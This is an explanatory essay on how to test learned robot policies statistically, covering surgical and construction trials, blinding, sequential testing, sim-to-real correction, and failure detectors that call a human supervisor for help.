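A standard that required a perfect record would reject many good robots. A robot that fails once in 1,000 trials on average has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 299 trials. If the standard allowed one failure in 473 trials, the same robot would pass 92% of the time, while a robot with a 1% failure rate would pass only about 5% of the time. The examiner has to choose the rule before the trials begin, because choosing it afterwards makes it easier for a bad robot to pass.

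The same calculation applies to any event, so the standard has to define which events to count. A suturing robot that drops its needle wastes a minute, while one that cuts an artery may kill the patient. Showing that dropped needles occur in less than 5% of operations takes 59 trials without a drop, but showing that cut arteries occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 trials without a cut.

### What the number covers

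The upper bound on the failure rate holds only for the conditions the testers sampled. Suppose the endoscope lens fogs in 2% of operations and the policy fails half the time when it does, so that the policy fails in at least 1% of operations. A laboratory that wipes the lens before each trial could run 3,000 trials without seeing a failure and conclude that the rate is below 0.1%. That bound would be correct for clean lenses, but the failure rate in the hospital would be at least ten times higher.

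One remedy is to test each condition separately, but the number of trials grows quickly. Five conditions with three settings each, such as three lamps, three camera angles and three kinds of tissue, make 3⁵ = 243 combinations. Bounding the failure rate below 1% in each combination takes 299 clean trials, or about 73,000 in total. That is far too few if all 243 bounds have to hold together. A robot that fails 1% of the time in a combination still has a 5% chance of passing all 299 trials, so a few wrong passes are likely across 243 combinations. Keeping the chance of even one wrong pass below 5% takes 845 clean trials per combination, or about 205,000 in total.

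Testers can run far fewer trials if they accept a weaker claim. If they draw 3,000 trials at random from the conditions the robot will meet in use, and none fails, they have bounded the average failure rate at 0.1%. But a condition that occurs once in 1,000 operations would appear in only about three of those trials, so the robot could still fail often in that condition. Testers could also cover every pair of settings. Eleven well-chosen combinations include each pair at least once, which takes about 3,300 trials at 299 per combination. This would catch interactions between two changes, like those Fei and colleagues found in simulation, but it would not bound the failure rate in the other 232 combinations.

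Repeated trials on the same specimen also provide less evidence than their number suggests. *EndoRSI* (2026) describes an endoscope robot that had to steer its tip from one end of an excised pig windpipe to the other. The researchers used six windpipes in two groups of three and made seven attempts per windpipe under each condition, for a total of 21 attempts per condition in each group. They treated the windpipes as the independent units and the seven attempts as technical repetitions.

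How much this matters depends on how alike the attempts on one specimen are. If ρ is the correlation between them and m is the number of attempts per specimen, n attempts are worth roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0, the 21 attempts count in full, and a clean record would bound the failure rate at 13%. With ρ = 0.5 they are worth about five, and the bound rises to 43%. If the outcome depends entirely on the windpipe, they are worth three, and the bound is 63%. Patients and building sites behave like windpipes in this respect. A thousand stitches in ten patients support a strong claim about those ten patients and a weak one about the eleventh.

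A trial without failures also counts only for the version of the policy the robot was running. After the manufacturer retrains the policy, the earlier trials are evidence about a related system, and a strict count of failure-free trials for the new version starts again from zero.

### Eight gallbladders

The best-known trial of a learned surgical policy is the one on pig gallbladders mentioned at the start. In *SRT-H*, published in *Science Robotics* in July 2025, Kim, Chen and colleagues let a policy control a da Vinci robot through the clipping and cutting phase of a gallbladder removal. In this phase, the surgeon closes off and cuts the duct that carries bile and the artery that feeds the gallbladder.

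The training data in *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) came from 34 excised pig organs. Two research assistants, trained by a surgical resident, recorded more than 18,000 demonstrations lasting about 20 hours in total. *ImitateCholec* divides the clipping and cutting phase into 17 tasks. The robot grasps the gallbladder, places three clips on the first tube, cuts it, and does the same to the second tube, returning to a home position after each clip and cut. To get many demonstrations from one organ, in every repetition but the last the assistants used clips that didn't lock and stopped the scissors before they closed.

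The assistant began some demonstrations by deliberately putting the instrument in the wrong place, such as beside the tube it was meant to grip, and then showed how to recover. These demonstrations give the policy examples of recovery to imitate when it drifts off course, which recordings of successes alone do not provide.

The policy has two levels. According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary of the experiment, the upper level takes the five most recent endoscope images every three seconds and outputs the next task, a yes-or-no flag for whether something needs correcting, and a correction in words, such as an instruction to move the right arm to the right. The lower level receives the correction if the flag is yes and the task otherwise. It combines that instruction with images from the endoscope and two wrist cameras to produce about two seconds of movement.

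The training data pair similar scenes with different corrections, which pushed the lower level to learn what the words mean. This makes it less likely than the simulated policies to ignore instructions, as they did. A surgeon can also speak corrections, which *SRT-H* presents as a way to keep the robot easy to steer.

Kim and colleagues then tested the policy on eight organs that were not in its training data. It completed all 17 tasks on all eight, and no surgeon intervened. People still loaded the clips and changed the tools, which is normally a nurse's job. The policy made mistakes and corrected them. In one recording, the clip applier reached around both tubes instead of one, and the upper level redirected it. In others, the applier overshot the tube or the gripper missed the gallbladder. In a separate demonstration, the policy still worked when the team added red dye to imitate blood,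 which had not appeared in training.

The researchers also tested reduced versions of the policy to find out which parts mattered. One had no corrective instructions, one had no wrist cameras, one lacked the upper level's extra training on corrections made during live runs, and one replaced the two levels with a single model. The researchers compared the versions on success, duration and recovery from bad positions. An assessor can use this kind of comparison to identify the parts whose failure would prevent recovery. If recovery depends on the wrist cameras, for instance, the robot should stop when one of them fails.

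Eight successes in eight trials are impressive for such a long sequence, but at 95% confidence they are compatible with a true success rate as low as 69%, since 0.05^(1/8) is about 0.69. Counting tasks instead of operations doesn't raise this bound. With 17 tasks on each of eight organs, there were 136 successes, so if the tasks were independent, the upper bound on failure would be about 2.2% per task. But an operation needs all 17 tasks to succeed, and 0.978^17 is again about 0.69.

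If surgeons injure the main bile duct in 3 of every 1,000 gallbladder removals, showing that a robot does no worse would take about 1,000 robotic removals without that injury.

Some failures might come from errors in the upper level. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* reports that its accuracy is 97% for the next task, 95% for the flag and 70% for the choice among 18 corrections. The upper level makes a decision every three seconds, so about five of the 100 flags in five minutes of surgery would be wrong. Most such errors are harmless because the next decision comes three seconds later. A wrong correction is more serious when the scissors are already around a tube, and eight operations are too few to show how often that happens.

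The conditions were also easier than in a patient. Excised organs don't bleed or move with breathing. In the recording sessions that Hansen and colleagues describe, a third robot arm held the organ still, the endoscope stayed fixed, and a person had already dissected the tissue so that both tubes were clearly visible. The researchers excluded about 10% of organs because the artery crossed the duct or branched, though a surgeon's judgement matters most when anatomy is unusual. If the eight test organs were selected the same way, the result doesn't apply to roughly one pig in ten.

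In a preliminary comparison, the robot moved less, and more smoothly, than an expert surgeon but took about 41% longer. The team modified the instruments so that they did not clip or cut, which let the robot and the surgeon work on the same organs. The comparison therefore does not measure the quality of the clips.

Axel Krieger, one of the researchers, told Science Friday that a surgeon would supervise the robot and could always stop it and finish by hand. That plan is reasonable, but the trial provided no evidence for it because nobody needed to take over in the eight operations. The researchers therefore didn't learn how long a takeover takes or what state the tissue is in when the surgeon gets control.

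### Live animals

Work on live tissue has since gone further, though with more human help. In 2022 an earlier robot, STAR, joined bowel in live pigs using an engineered planner and markers on the tissue. Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, trained a policy to remove the appendix of a live rabbit with an electrically heated instrument. The researchers believe this is the first learned policy to have activated such an instrument inside a living animal. The paper is a preprint, and several of the researchers work for Rosota, a company in Seoul.

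The team collected the demonstrations without a robot, using sensors clipped to a surgeon's ordinary hand-held instruments to record position, rotation and whether the jaws were open. They trained the policy on 849 recordings from four rabbits. They then ran it once on each of four other rabbits, all on the same day. It completed the operation in three. In the fourth, the controller stopped the arm at hand-over because a joint was near its limit, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four rabbits survived the following week without visible complications.

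The policy was in control for 66 seconds in total, during which the instrument shaft stayed within 0.84 millimetres of the point where it entered the abdomen. The controller would have aborted at 5 millimetres. The heated instrument could fire only if several conditions held at once, including closed jaws, two consecutive requests from the policy and a separate switch in the operator's hands. These are conventional safety functions around a learned policy, and one of them worked as intended in the fourth rabbit.

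The surgeon also made the most important decision, which was when the robot should cut. The policy requires the current phase as an input: approach, lift, approach the cut, or cut. Software was supposed to identify the phase from the video, but with the endoscope used on the rabbits, its output matched the surgeon's judgment only 24.6% of the time. The surgeon therefore selected the phase by pressing a key. A change of camera had disabled this part of the system while the rest still worked, and the team discovered the failure on a dead rabbit, before it could cause harm.

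Three successes in four trials are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 25%. Excluding the fourth rabbit because the policy never moved gives three successes in three and raises the lower bound to 37%. Whether to exclude it depends on the claim being made. A hospital buys the whole system, so for its purposes the abort counts as a failure, though a safe one.

The rabbit work also showed the risk of approving an update to a policy because it fits recorded data better. Yee and colleagues compared 31 designs in a simulator built from a rabbit's organs, with 16 runs each. As they let training adjust more of the image model, the error in the policy's predictions of the surgeon's recorded movements fell from 0.152 to 0.142, but the share of runs in which the robot forced an instrument too far off its entry point rose from 6% to 69%.

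The best of the 31 designs completed 13 of its 16 simulated runs (81%). Picking the best of many designs inflates its score. If every design had a 50% chance of success on each run, there would still be about a 28% chance that at least one completed 13 or more. The best design therefore needed fresh trials, and the team ran 15 sessions on a dead rabbit. None had an entry-point violation, compared with 19% of simulated runs. That is encouraging, but with so few sessions the true violation rate could still be as high as about 18% per session, at 95% confidence.

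Cutting soft tissue remains hard even for systems that track its shape. *ProCut* (2026) describes a robot that estimates how each cut has changed the tissue and then replans. In ten trials on real tissue, five succeeded and two more recovered after going wrong. Two failed because the software misread the image, and one because it misjudged the cut. Five successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 19% to 81%.

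Cockerill (2026), in *World First*, reports that surgeons used humanoid robots in July 2026 to remove gallbladders from live pigs. The surgeon controlled every movement from a console, so there was no learned policy to test.

*Surgical First*, an article in The Brighter Side of News, describes two operations that engineers and surgeons at the University of California San Diego reported in *Nature*. One used a robot with a human assistant, and the other briefly used two robots together. Neither operation required a switch to conventional surgery. The robots are about five feet tall, weigh roughly 60 pounds and held ordinary surgical tools through adapters. In laboratory tests, their average error was 1.3 millimetres along a straight line but 10.4 millimetres around a circle. Control delays, overheating and repeated recalibration interrupted the work.

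These trials show that the humanoid's body can hold tools inside a breathing animal while a surgeon compensates for its errors. The gallbladder trial by Kim and colleagues tested a policy on a precise, established robot with still tissue. Running that policy on the humanoid would remove the surgeon and introduce errors that were absent from its training, so the combination would need its own trials.

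### Hours on a building site

Testers can count surgical trials by operation, because each operation has a beginning and an end. An excavator or a sanding robot works continuously, so testers count hours instead. By the same reasoning, T hours without an incident put an upper bound of about 3/T per hour on the incident rate.

If an excavator with a learned policy works for 400 hours on one site and nobody is hurt, the 95% upper confidence bound on its injury rate is 0.0075 per hour. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is 15 injuries a year, which no contractor would accept. A safety function at performance level d must fail dangerously less than once in a million hours. Proving that by running the machine would take 3 million hours without a dangerous failure, or 1,500 machine-years. For this reason, field trials can't replace a separate safety layer, and an assessor should be suspicious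 of a maker who offers accident-free hours as a substitute.

Trials provide much more evidence about frequent events, and the most informative of these is human intervention. If the supervisor stopped the excavator 12 times in those 400 hours, the policy needed help about once every 33 hours. The absence of injuries then reflects both the policy and the supervisor, so it is weak evidence of what would happen if the company put one supervisor in charge of five machines.

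Intervention counts also depend on whether the supervisor is nervous and stops the bucket whenever it swings towards a fence, or is bored and waits too long. Independent reviewers can reduce this problem by watching the recordings and judging what would have happened without each stop. For example, they might find that nine of the 12 stops were unnecessary, two prevented damage to the trench and one prevented contact with a worker. That last stop counts as a failure of the policy even though the trial ended without an accident.

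When a company announces how many cubic metres its excavator has moved, it is reporting productivity. To judge safety, a buyer also needs to know the hours run, the reason for each intervention, the soil and weather conditions, and whether workers from other trades could enter the working area. A month of digging dry sand inside a fence does not show that the machine can safely dig wet clay beside a footpath.

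Drilling robots produce trials faster. A robot that drills 300 holes a day could complete 3,000 in ten working days. But if the danger is an unmarked cable, 3,000 holes in one slab are closer to one trial than to 3,000, because they share the same concrete, lighting and wiring. Spreading the holes over ten buildings would take little more drilling time and provide much better evidence. The examiner could also build a test slab with cables in known positions, which would produce hundreds of dangerous cases without waiting for them to occur or harming anyone. The same method works for a sanding robot, with an instrumented dummy in place of the plasterer.

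### Blinding and order

The person who runs a robot trial affects its outcome in small ways. They reset the scene, decide when to count an unfinished attempt as a failure, and judge borderline results. If they know they are testing the new version, they may place a cup in a slightly easier position or give the arm a few more seconds.

In a *blinded* trial, the tester doesn't know which policy is running. A computer chooses the policy and hides its name until the tester has recorded the result. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues, 2025) reports blinded trials at Toyota Research Institute that compared policies trained on many tasks with policies trained on one. In RoboArena, a network of robot laboratories, evaluators at many sites each run two unnamed policies on the same task and record which did better.

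The order of the trials also matters. Motors warm up, daylight fades, tissue dries out and the tester gets better at resetting the scene. If all the trials of policy A come before those of policy B, these changes look like a difference between the policies. Randomizing the order spreads them across both. *EndoRSI* tested the first three windpipes in blocks, one condition after another, and interleaved the conditions on the next three. It analysed the two groups separately because the order and the set of conditions differed.

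A safety trial needs a supervisor who can stop the robot. If the supervisor knows which version is running, they will probably be quicker to stop the one they trust less, so that version will show more interventions and less damage than it otherwise would. Blinding the supervisor removes this bias but also withholds information they might need to protect a patient. The supervisor can be blinded in trials on excised tissue or a closed site. In a live operation, it makes more sense to tell the surgeon which version is running and have blinded reviewers score the recordings afterwards.

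A blinded comparison in one laboratory kitchen shows which policy is better in that kitchen, but blinding doesn't make the result more representative of other kitchens. Physical Intelligence, the company behind the π models, took π0.5 into homes that were not in its training data, which is a better test of whether it copes with new places. The independent unit is still the home, so if a robot succeeds ten times in each of three new homes, the evidence about new homes is closer to three successes than to thirty.

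### Stopping early

Testers naturally look at results as they come in and are tempted to stop once the results look convincing. Stopping this way raises the risk of declaring a difference that doesn't exist. If that risk is 5% when testers look at the data once, it rises to about 14% when they look five times, at evenly spaced points, and stop at the first significant result.

A *sequential test* sets stricter limits from the start so that testers can check the results repeatedly without raising the overall risk of a false result. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) presents one for comparing two policies. After each pair of trials, the tester checks whether the evidence has crossed a limit and continues if it hasn't. Testers can stop after a few trials if the difference is large, which matters when each trial uses up an organ, but they need many trials if the policies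 perform similarly.

The older form of the idea, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, suits a pass-or-fail examination of a single robot. The examiner names an acceptable failure rate p₀ and an unacceptable one p₁. After n trials with k failures, the ratio

(p₁/p₀)^k × ((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))^(n−k)

measures how much better the unacceptable rate explains the results than the acceptable one. If the examiner tolerates a 5% risk of error in either direction, the robot fails when the ratio reaches 19 and passes when it falls to 1/19.

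If the acceptable failure rate is 1 in 1,000 and the unacceptable rate is 1 in 100, a robot with no failures passes a sequential test after 326 trials. Each failure adds about 255 trials. Two failures within the first 185 trials end the test, so a robot that fails one time in ten would usually be rejected after about 20. A robot that fails once needs 581 trials to pass. A fixed plan that allows one failure needs only 473, but testers would have to choose that allowance in advance. For trials on animals, the stronger argument for sequential testing is that it rejects bad robots early.

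### Combining simulated and real trials

Simulated trials cost less than real ones, but their results are biased. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela et al., 2025) uses a method called prediction-powered inference to correct the results of many simulated trials with a few real ones, which are unbiased.

The testers first run the policy in simulation under N randomly chosen conditions. They then choose n further conditions in the same way and run each one twice, once in the simulator and once on the robot. The estimate of the real success rate is

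(average of the N simulated results) + (average of real minus simulated result over the n pairs).

Suppose a robot succeeds in 80% of 10,000 simulated runs. In 100 pairs of real and simulated trials, the real robot succeeds six times where the simulated one fails, and fails once where the simulated one succeeds. The correction is therefore +5 points, which raises the estimate to 85%. Its standard error, the typical size of the chance error, is about 2.6 points. With the 100 real trials alone, the standard error would be 3.6 points, and reducing it to 2.6 would take about 185 real trials.

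The gain in precision depends on how often the simulated and real results match on individual runs. A simulator that is wrong on average can still be useful, because the pairs measure its bias. But if the results had differed in 16 of the 100 pairs instead of seven, the combined estimate would have been less precise than the real trials alone. A refinement of the method limits this loss by giving the simulated results less weight when they predict the real ones poorly.

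The method also assumes that the testers draw the pairs and the other simulated conditions from the same population, and that this population matches the robot's intended use. If all the real trials use healthy tissue, the correction applies only to healthy tissue, and the calculation can't measure the simulator's error on scar tissue. In each pair, the simulated run must also start from the same situation as the real trial.

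Surgical researchers have built tools that could supply pairs of real and simulated runs. In *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK*, Zbinden, Nelson and colleagues (2025) trained a video generator on recordings from a da Vinci robot to serve as a simulator. They tested policies on the real robot, saved the first image of each run, and started the simulated runs from those images. A second model classified each video as a success or failure.

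Simulated and real success rates correlated strongly when the robot picked up and passed needles, made stitches and tied knots on a practice pad. Zbinden and colleagues call their results for pig gallbladders preliminary. They ran each policy only ten times per task on the real robot, so even a policy that succeeded every time could have a true success rate of 74%. They regard a real trial as the necessary last step because soft tissue is difficult to simulate.

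Simulation helps much less with estimating the rate of rare injuries than with estimating average success. More simulated runs can estimate more precisely how often injuries occur in the simulator, but only paired trials, which test the same condition on the real robot and in simulation, can reveal real injuries that the simulator misses. If 200 pairs contain no missed injury, the rate of missed injuries could still be as high as 3/200, or 1.5%, at 95% confidence. A million extra simulated runs would not lower that limit, so showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 still takes about 3,000 real trials.

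## Experiments on robots that detect trouble and call for help

Few makers will run 3,000 real trials, so some dangerous failures will first appear in use. A robot can limit the damage if it detects that a run is going wrong, enters a safe state and hands the decision to a person. Researchers have built several detectors for this purpose and tested them on physical robots. Most of these experiments end when the detector raises an alarm, without a person responding to it.

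### What an escalation pathway needs

The alarm is only one part of an escalation pathway. Before the robot starts work, its maker and the hospital or contractor have to settle six things:

- a signal that something is wrong, such as unfamiliar camera images or rising force on a drill bit
- a threshold at which the signal triggers a call
- a safe state in which the robot waits
- a named person who gets the call
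- a time limit for the answer
- a fallback if nobody answers

The call for help needs to go to a named person, because a call to "the ward" or "the site office" may go unanswered if everyone there assumes someone else will respond.

The time limit depends on how long the robot's safe state remains safe. If a care robot can support a half-raised patient for two minutes and needs 30 seconds to lower them, it has to start lowering them after 90 seconds without an answer. A delivery robot parked against a wall can wait much longer, unless a patient needs the medicines inside it.

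The alarm also has to come early enough. If a robot needs half a second to stop its blade, an alarm a quarter of a second before a wrong cut is too late.

### Setting the alarm level

The trouble signal is a number that software recalculates throughout the run, and the robot calls for help when the number rises above a threshold. Most of the experiments set this threshold using *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that calculates it from earlier runs.

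The engineer records n successful runs, notes the highest value the signal reached in each, and sorts these scores from smallest to largest. The alarm level is the score in position

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where α is the share of false alarms the engineer will accept and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 runs and α = 0.05, k is 95, so the alarm level is the 95th smallest score.

Suppose the robot completes one more successful run under the same conditions. Its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the alarm level only if it takes one of the top five places, which has a probability of 5%. In general, the probability is (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1), which is never more than α. This holds whatever the signal measures and however the scores are distributed.

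The method needs at least 19 successful runs for a 5% limit and at least 99 for a 1% limit. With only ten runs and α = 0.05, k is 11, and there is no 11th score. The limit holds on average over all the sets of runs the engineer might have recorded. With a 5% limit and one particular set of 99 runs, the true false-alarm rate could be 2% or 10%.

Each score needs to be the highest value in a whole run. If the engineer instead let 5% of individual readings exceed the level, a run with 100 independent readings would trigger a false alarm more than 99% of the time.

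The calculation assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, and distribution shift breaks this assumption. For example, if the scores of successful runs are spread evenly between 0 and 100, the alarm level is about 95. If dust on the lens then adds 20 points to every score but the robot still does its job, every run that would have scored above 75 triggers a call, and the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 25%. The maker can bring the rate back to 5% by recording new successful runs in dust, but this works only for conditions that somebody has foreseen.

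Even in unchanged conditions, the method limits only false alarms. An alarm that never sounds would meet any such limit and miss every failure. To limit missed failures in the same way, the engineer would need failed runs. If the engineer had 19 and set the alarm at their lowest score, the next failure of the same kind would have at most a 5% chance of scoring lower and going unnoticed. Researchers often avoid collecting failures because failures can damage the robot and its surroundings and are too varied to list. An examiner could still stage some safely, for instance on excised tissue or a test slab with buried cables.

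### Asking about the plan

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applied conformal prediction to robots that plan with a language model. The model proposes four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth option for anything not listed. The model gives each option a confidence score, and the robot keeps the options that score above a threshold. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

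In one of the paper's examples, someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, but there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. Suppose the model gives the plastic bowl a confidence of 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.35. With a threshold of 0.3, both bowls are above the threshold, so the robot asks which one the person means. With a threshold of 0.4, only the plastic bowl is, and the robot picks it without asking.

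Ren and colleagues used 400 example situations, in which they knew the right step, to set the threshold so that the right step would stay on the list in a given share of new situations, such as 85%. Their guarantee limits how often the robot overlooks the right step, but not how often it calls for help. It holds only if the person answers correctly and the robot can carry out the chosen step.

In one experiment, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, which the robot knew only in part. It succeeded in 74% of 50 trials, against a target of 75%, while the same planner without help succeeded in 38%. But it asked for help at 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of trials. In another experiment, a mobile robot in an office kitchen had a correct plan in 87% of trials but completed the task in only 76%. The difference came from errors in carrying out the steps, which the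 guarantee does not cover.

Ren and colleagues repeated the kitchen planning without the physical robot, using an older language model with a strong bias towards certain answer letters. The plans were equally good, but the share of cases needing help rose from 67% to 86%. A poor planner can therefore meet the same success target by asking people for help more often. *LBAP* (2024), a follow-up, adds a check on whether each option is feasible, to match the model's confidence more closely to actual success.

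A surgeon who is already watching the robot could probably tolerate one question in almost every operation, especially if the question is which tube to clip. The same rate would be a serious problem for someone supervising a fleet of robots.

### Watching the movements

Many learned policies produce movements directly, without a written list of options, so a detector has to work from the policy's inputs, its planned movements or the numbers inside the model. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained detectors only on successful runs. Their most consistent signal measures how unusual the camera images and joint positions are compared with those in successful demonstrations.

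They tested it on four simulated tasks, including runs in which the camera jumped 10 centimetres upwards partway through, and on a physical two-armed robot that folded a towel and wiped up a spill. Their main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged. Guessing would score 50%. The best signals averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the physical robot. These figures are somewhat inflated because they use whichever signal did best in each setting, which a maker could not know in advance.

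Xu and colleagues tested distribution shift on a physical robot by crumpling the towel and putting a spatula beside it, or by swapping the usual white or grey towel for a green one. With thresholds set in ordinary conditions, most detectors did worse, and some flagged most of the successful runs. The researchers point out that the robot was often slow and jerky in these runs, so some of them should perhaps count as failures. In most of the physical set-ups, they also had too few successful runs to set the width of a 5% alarm band, which requires at least 19.

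*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) combines two signals. The first measures how unfamiliar an image is, using two small neural networks. One has fixed random weights, and the other is trained to copy its outputs on images from successful runs, so their outputs differ more on unfamiliar images. The second signal measures how scattered the policy's planned movements are when it generates many plans for the same moment. Because a task can have several good solutions, such as passing an obstacle on the left or the right, this signal rises when the plans do not fall into clear groups, rather than whenever they differ.

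The alarm sounds only if both signals stay high over a short period, which avoids calls for help over changes the policy can handle, such as a new tablecloth. Römer and colleagues tested the detector on three simulated tasks and two physical ones (folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair). They varied conditions such as the size of the blocks and the starting position of the chair.

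With a conformal alarm level, the detector caught 72% of failures and flagged 16% of successful runs. That false alarm rate was well above the nominal limits of 1% to 10%, as one would expect under changed conditions. A version with a separate level for each moment of the run caught 91% of failures but flagged 35% of successes. That version limits false alarms only at each moment, so it doesn't guarantee a limit over the whole run. Balanced accuracy was 96% for pushing the chair but 66% for sorting blocks.

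Each of these detectors monitored a policy that had learned a single task. A VLA model in a hospital would also get requests that were not used to train or calibrate its detector. *SAFE* (2025) tests this case. Its detector uses the VLA model's internal values just before the model converts them into movements, and learns from successful and failed runs which patterns in those values precede failure.

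On a physical arm, the researchers recorded 30 successes and 30 failures for each of 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer or putting a lid on a pot, and kept three tasks out of the detector's training. The detector scored a randomly chosen failure higher than a randomly chosen success 87% of the time on familiar tasks but only 64% of the time on new ones. Guessing would give 50%. In simulation the rate fell only from about 81% to 78%, so simulated results alone would have understated the drop on the physical robot. The limit on false alarms held for new tasks in only two of the five sets of experiments.

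None of these detectors was tested on a surgical or construction robot. The closest surgical case is the handover in the rabbit trial, but a fixed rule about joint limits triggered it rather than a measure of the policy's uncertainty. The pig gallbladder trial used a learned flag for trouble, but to correct the robot rather than to call the surgeon.

### How early the alarms come

A detection rate is a poor measure of safety unless the alarm comes before the harm. Römer and colleagues report that the version of their detector that caught 91% of failures raised the alarm, on average, 30% of the way through the maximum run length, while the version that caught 72% raised it 47% of the way through. These averages are measured from the start of the run and include only failures that the detector caught. They do not show how much time was left before something went wrong.

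In some of Xu and colleagues' examples, the alarm came at the moment of failure, such as when a part slipped out of the gripper or a hammer fell. That is soon enough to stop the robot from continuing with an empty gripper, but too late to keep a façade panel from falling onto a walkway.

*SAFE* compared its detector's alarms with the moments when people watching recordings of failed runs said they would have taken over. In simulation, the detector often raised the alarm before that point, and for one policy it flagged 40% of failures after the first step. It may partly have been recognising tasks or starting positions in which that policy usually fails. Such an alarm would still be useful, because a robot that stops before touching anything is usually in a safe state. In two examples from the physical arm, by contrast, the alarm came after the robot had frozen or the object had slipped.

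Detectors can also look better than they are because failed runs tend to last longer. The LIBERO simulator stops a run when the robot finishes the task, so failed runs always last until the time limit. A detector that only counted seconds could then separate failures from successes perfectly. *SAFE* corrected for this in its main simulated comparison by cutting all runs of a task to the same length, and an examiner should do the same.

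### Missed failures and overloaded supervisors

Suppose one person supervises 20 robots that each do 30 short tasks an hour, such as fetching items in a hospital store. If 5% of those 600 tasks trigger a false alarm, the supervisor gets 30 needless calls an hour, or one every two minutes.

The rates that Römer and colleagues measured would produce many more. The table assumes that 2% of the 600 tasks fail, which is 12 failures an hour.

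| Alarm rule | Failures caught | Successes flagged | Needless calls an hour | Missed failures an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both signals high, conformal band | 72% | 16% | 94 | 3.4 |
| Both signals high, separate level for each moment | 91% | 35% | 206 | 1.1 |
| Either signal high, one constant level | 93% | 57% | 335 | 0.8 |

Nobody could properly answer even 94 calls an hour. The tests deliberately included difficult conditions, so robots might call less often in ordinary work, but the tests show how quickly calls increase when a maker tries to catch the last few failures.

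Calls also delay one another. Return to the 5% false-alarm rate and suppose that the detector catches 90% of the 12 failures, for a total of about 40 calls an hour. If calls arrive at random, a standard queueing formula gives the average wait as

λ / (μ(μ − λ)),

where λ is the number of calls an hour and μ is the number the supervisor could answer in an hour. If a call takes one minute on average, μ is 60 and the average wait is two minutes. If it takes 90 seconds, μ is 40, the supervisor is busy all the time and the queue keeps growing. A time limit of 30 seconds would then mean little, because the robots would mostly be using their fallbacks.

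About three in four of those 40 calls are needless, so the supervisor may start pressing "continue" out of habit. A maker who wanted only two needless calls an hour from 600 tasks would have to set α at 1 in 300. This requires at least 299 successful calibration runs, and the higher alarm level would miss more failures. Giving each supervisor fewer robots or narrowing the operating domain may be better. Conventional software could also try a harmless remedy first, such as wiping the lens, and call only if the signal stays high.

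How readily a robot should call for help depends on the work. A surgeon usually supervises one robot and is already looking at the tissue, so a needless call takes only a few seconds, while a missed failure may cut an artery. This favors a low alarm threshold. In the hospital store, most failures are dropped boxes, and too many calls about them could delay the response to a robot that has trapped someone's hand. Calls about trapped people should have a separate, urgent line that goes ahead of the queue.

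### Mistakes without an alarm

The main objection to these detectors is that a policy can be wrong without showing any uncertainty. A drilling robot may give no sign before it hits a hidden cable, and a policy told to fetch butter may give none before it picks up alphabet soup. A detector that requires both an unfamiliar scene and inconsistent planned movements raises no alarm if either is missing.

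Some detectors also miss the same details as the policy. Römer and colleagues reuse the part of the policy that processes images, and the detector in *SAFE* uses the policy's internal numbers. This helps the detectors ignore differences that do not affect the robot's movements, but they cannot use details that the policy's image processing discards, such as the faint edge of a duct under fat. One change can then disable both the policy and its detector. In the rabbit trial, for example, the endoscope that caused errors in the phase software might also have disabled a detector that relied on the same images.

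Sinha and colleagues add that it is hard to define what is unfamiliar to a model trained partly on data from the internet. A scene may be unusual without posing a problem, or familiar and still dangerous. They argue that the measure of uncertainty has to relate to the task and help the robot decide what to do next, such as withdrawing or asking a person for help.

Detectors are still useful despite this objection, because without them a supervisor would have to notice every failure unaided. But an escalation pathway also needs calls for help that do not depend on the policy's uncertainty. The robot could always ask before an irreversible step, such as cutting a duct or digging close to a recorded pipe. A separate sensor with a fixed limit could trigger other calls. In a gallbladder removal, a mandatory call before each of the two cuts would add little work.

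Requiring a robot to call for help is useful only if the person it calls can find out the right answer. A surgeon can look at the duct again from another angle, but a site manager can't tell from a picture of a bare ceiling whether there is a cable inside, so the rule for construction would have to require a scan of the concrete.

### Two illustrative sequences

The following sequences are illustrations and do not come from any standard. The times would have to come from trials with the actual robot and staff.

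For a surgical robot that clips and cuts during a gallbladder removal:

1. The robot is about to place a clip when its image signal passes the alarm level. It would also call if the grip force passed a fixed limit or a camera failed, and it always calls before a cut.
2. It stops advancing, keeps its scissors open and switches off any heated instrument. If it is holding tissue, it lets the instrument move with the patient's breathing so that the tissue does not tear.
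3. A tone sounds at the console. The surgeon named on the operating list sees the endoscope image, the reason for the call and the choices available.
4. The surgeon has 15 seconds to choose a tube, take control or order the team to withdraw the instrument. If there is bleeding, the surgeon takes control immediately.
5. If the surgeon doesn't answer, a louder alarm alerts the assisting surgeon at the operating table.
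6. After another 15 seconds, the assistant opens the jaws with a manual release and withdraws the instrument. The robot cannot resume until the surgeon restarts it.

The robot does not withdraw by itself because it might pull on a half-closed clip.

For an excavator digging a trench without a driver:

1. The bucket meets much more resistance than the soil has given so far. The excavator would also call if its image signal passed the alarm level, and it always calls before digging within a metre of a recorded pipe.
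2. It stops and leaves the bucket where it is, because lifting it could tear a pipe. If the bucket is in the air, the machine lowers it to the ground, provided the scanners detect nobody below.
3. A light on the machine warns people nearby. The remote supervisor named on the shift list gets a picture, the bucket's position and the force readings.
4. The supervisor has two minutes to answer. They can restart the machine if the obstacle is clearly a rock, or keep it stopped and send someone to expose the object by hand.
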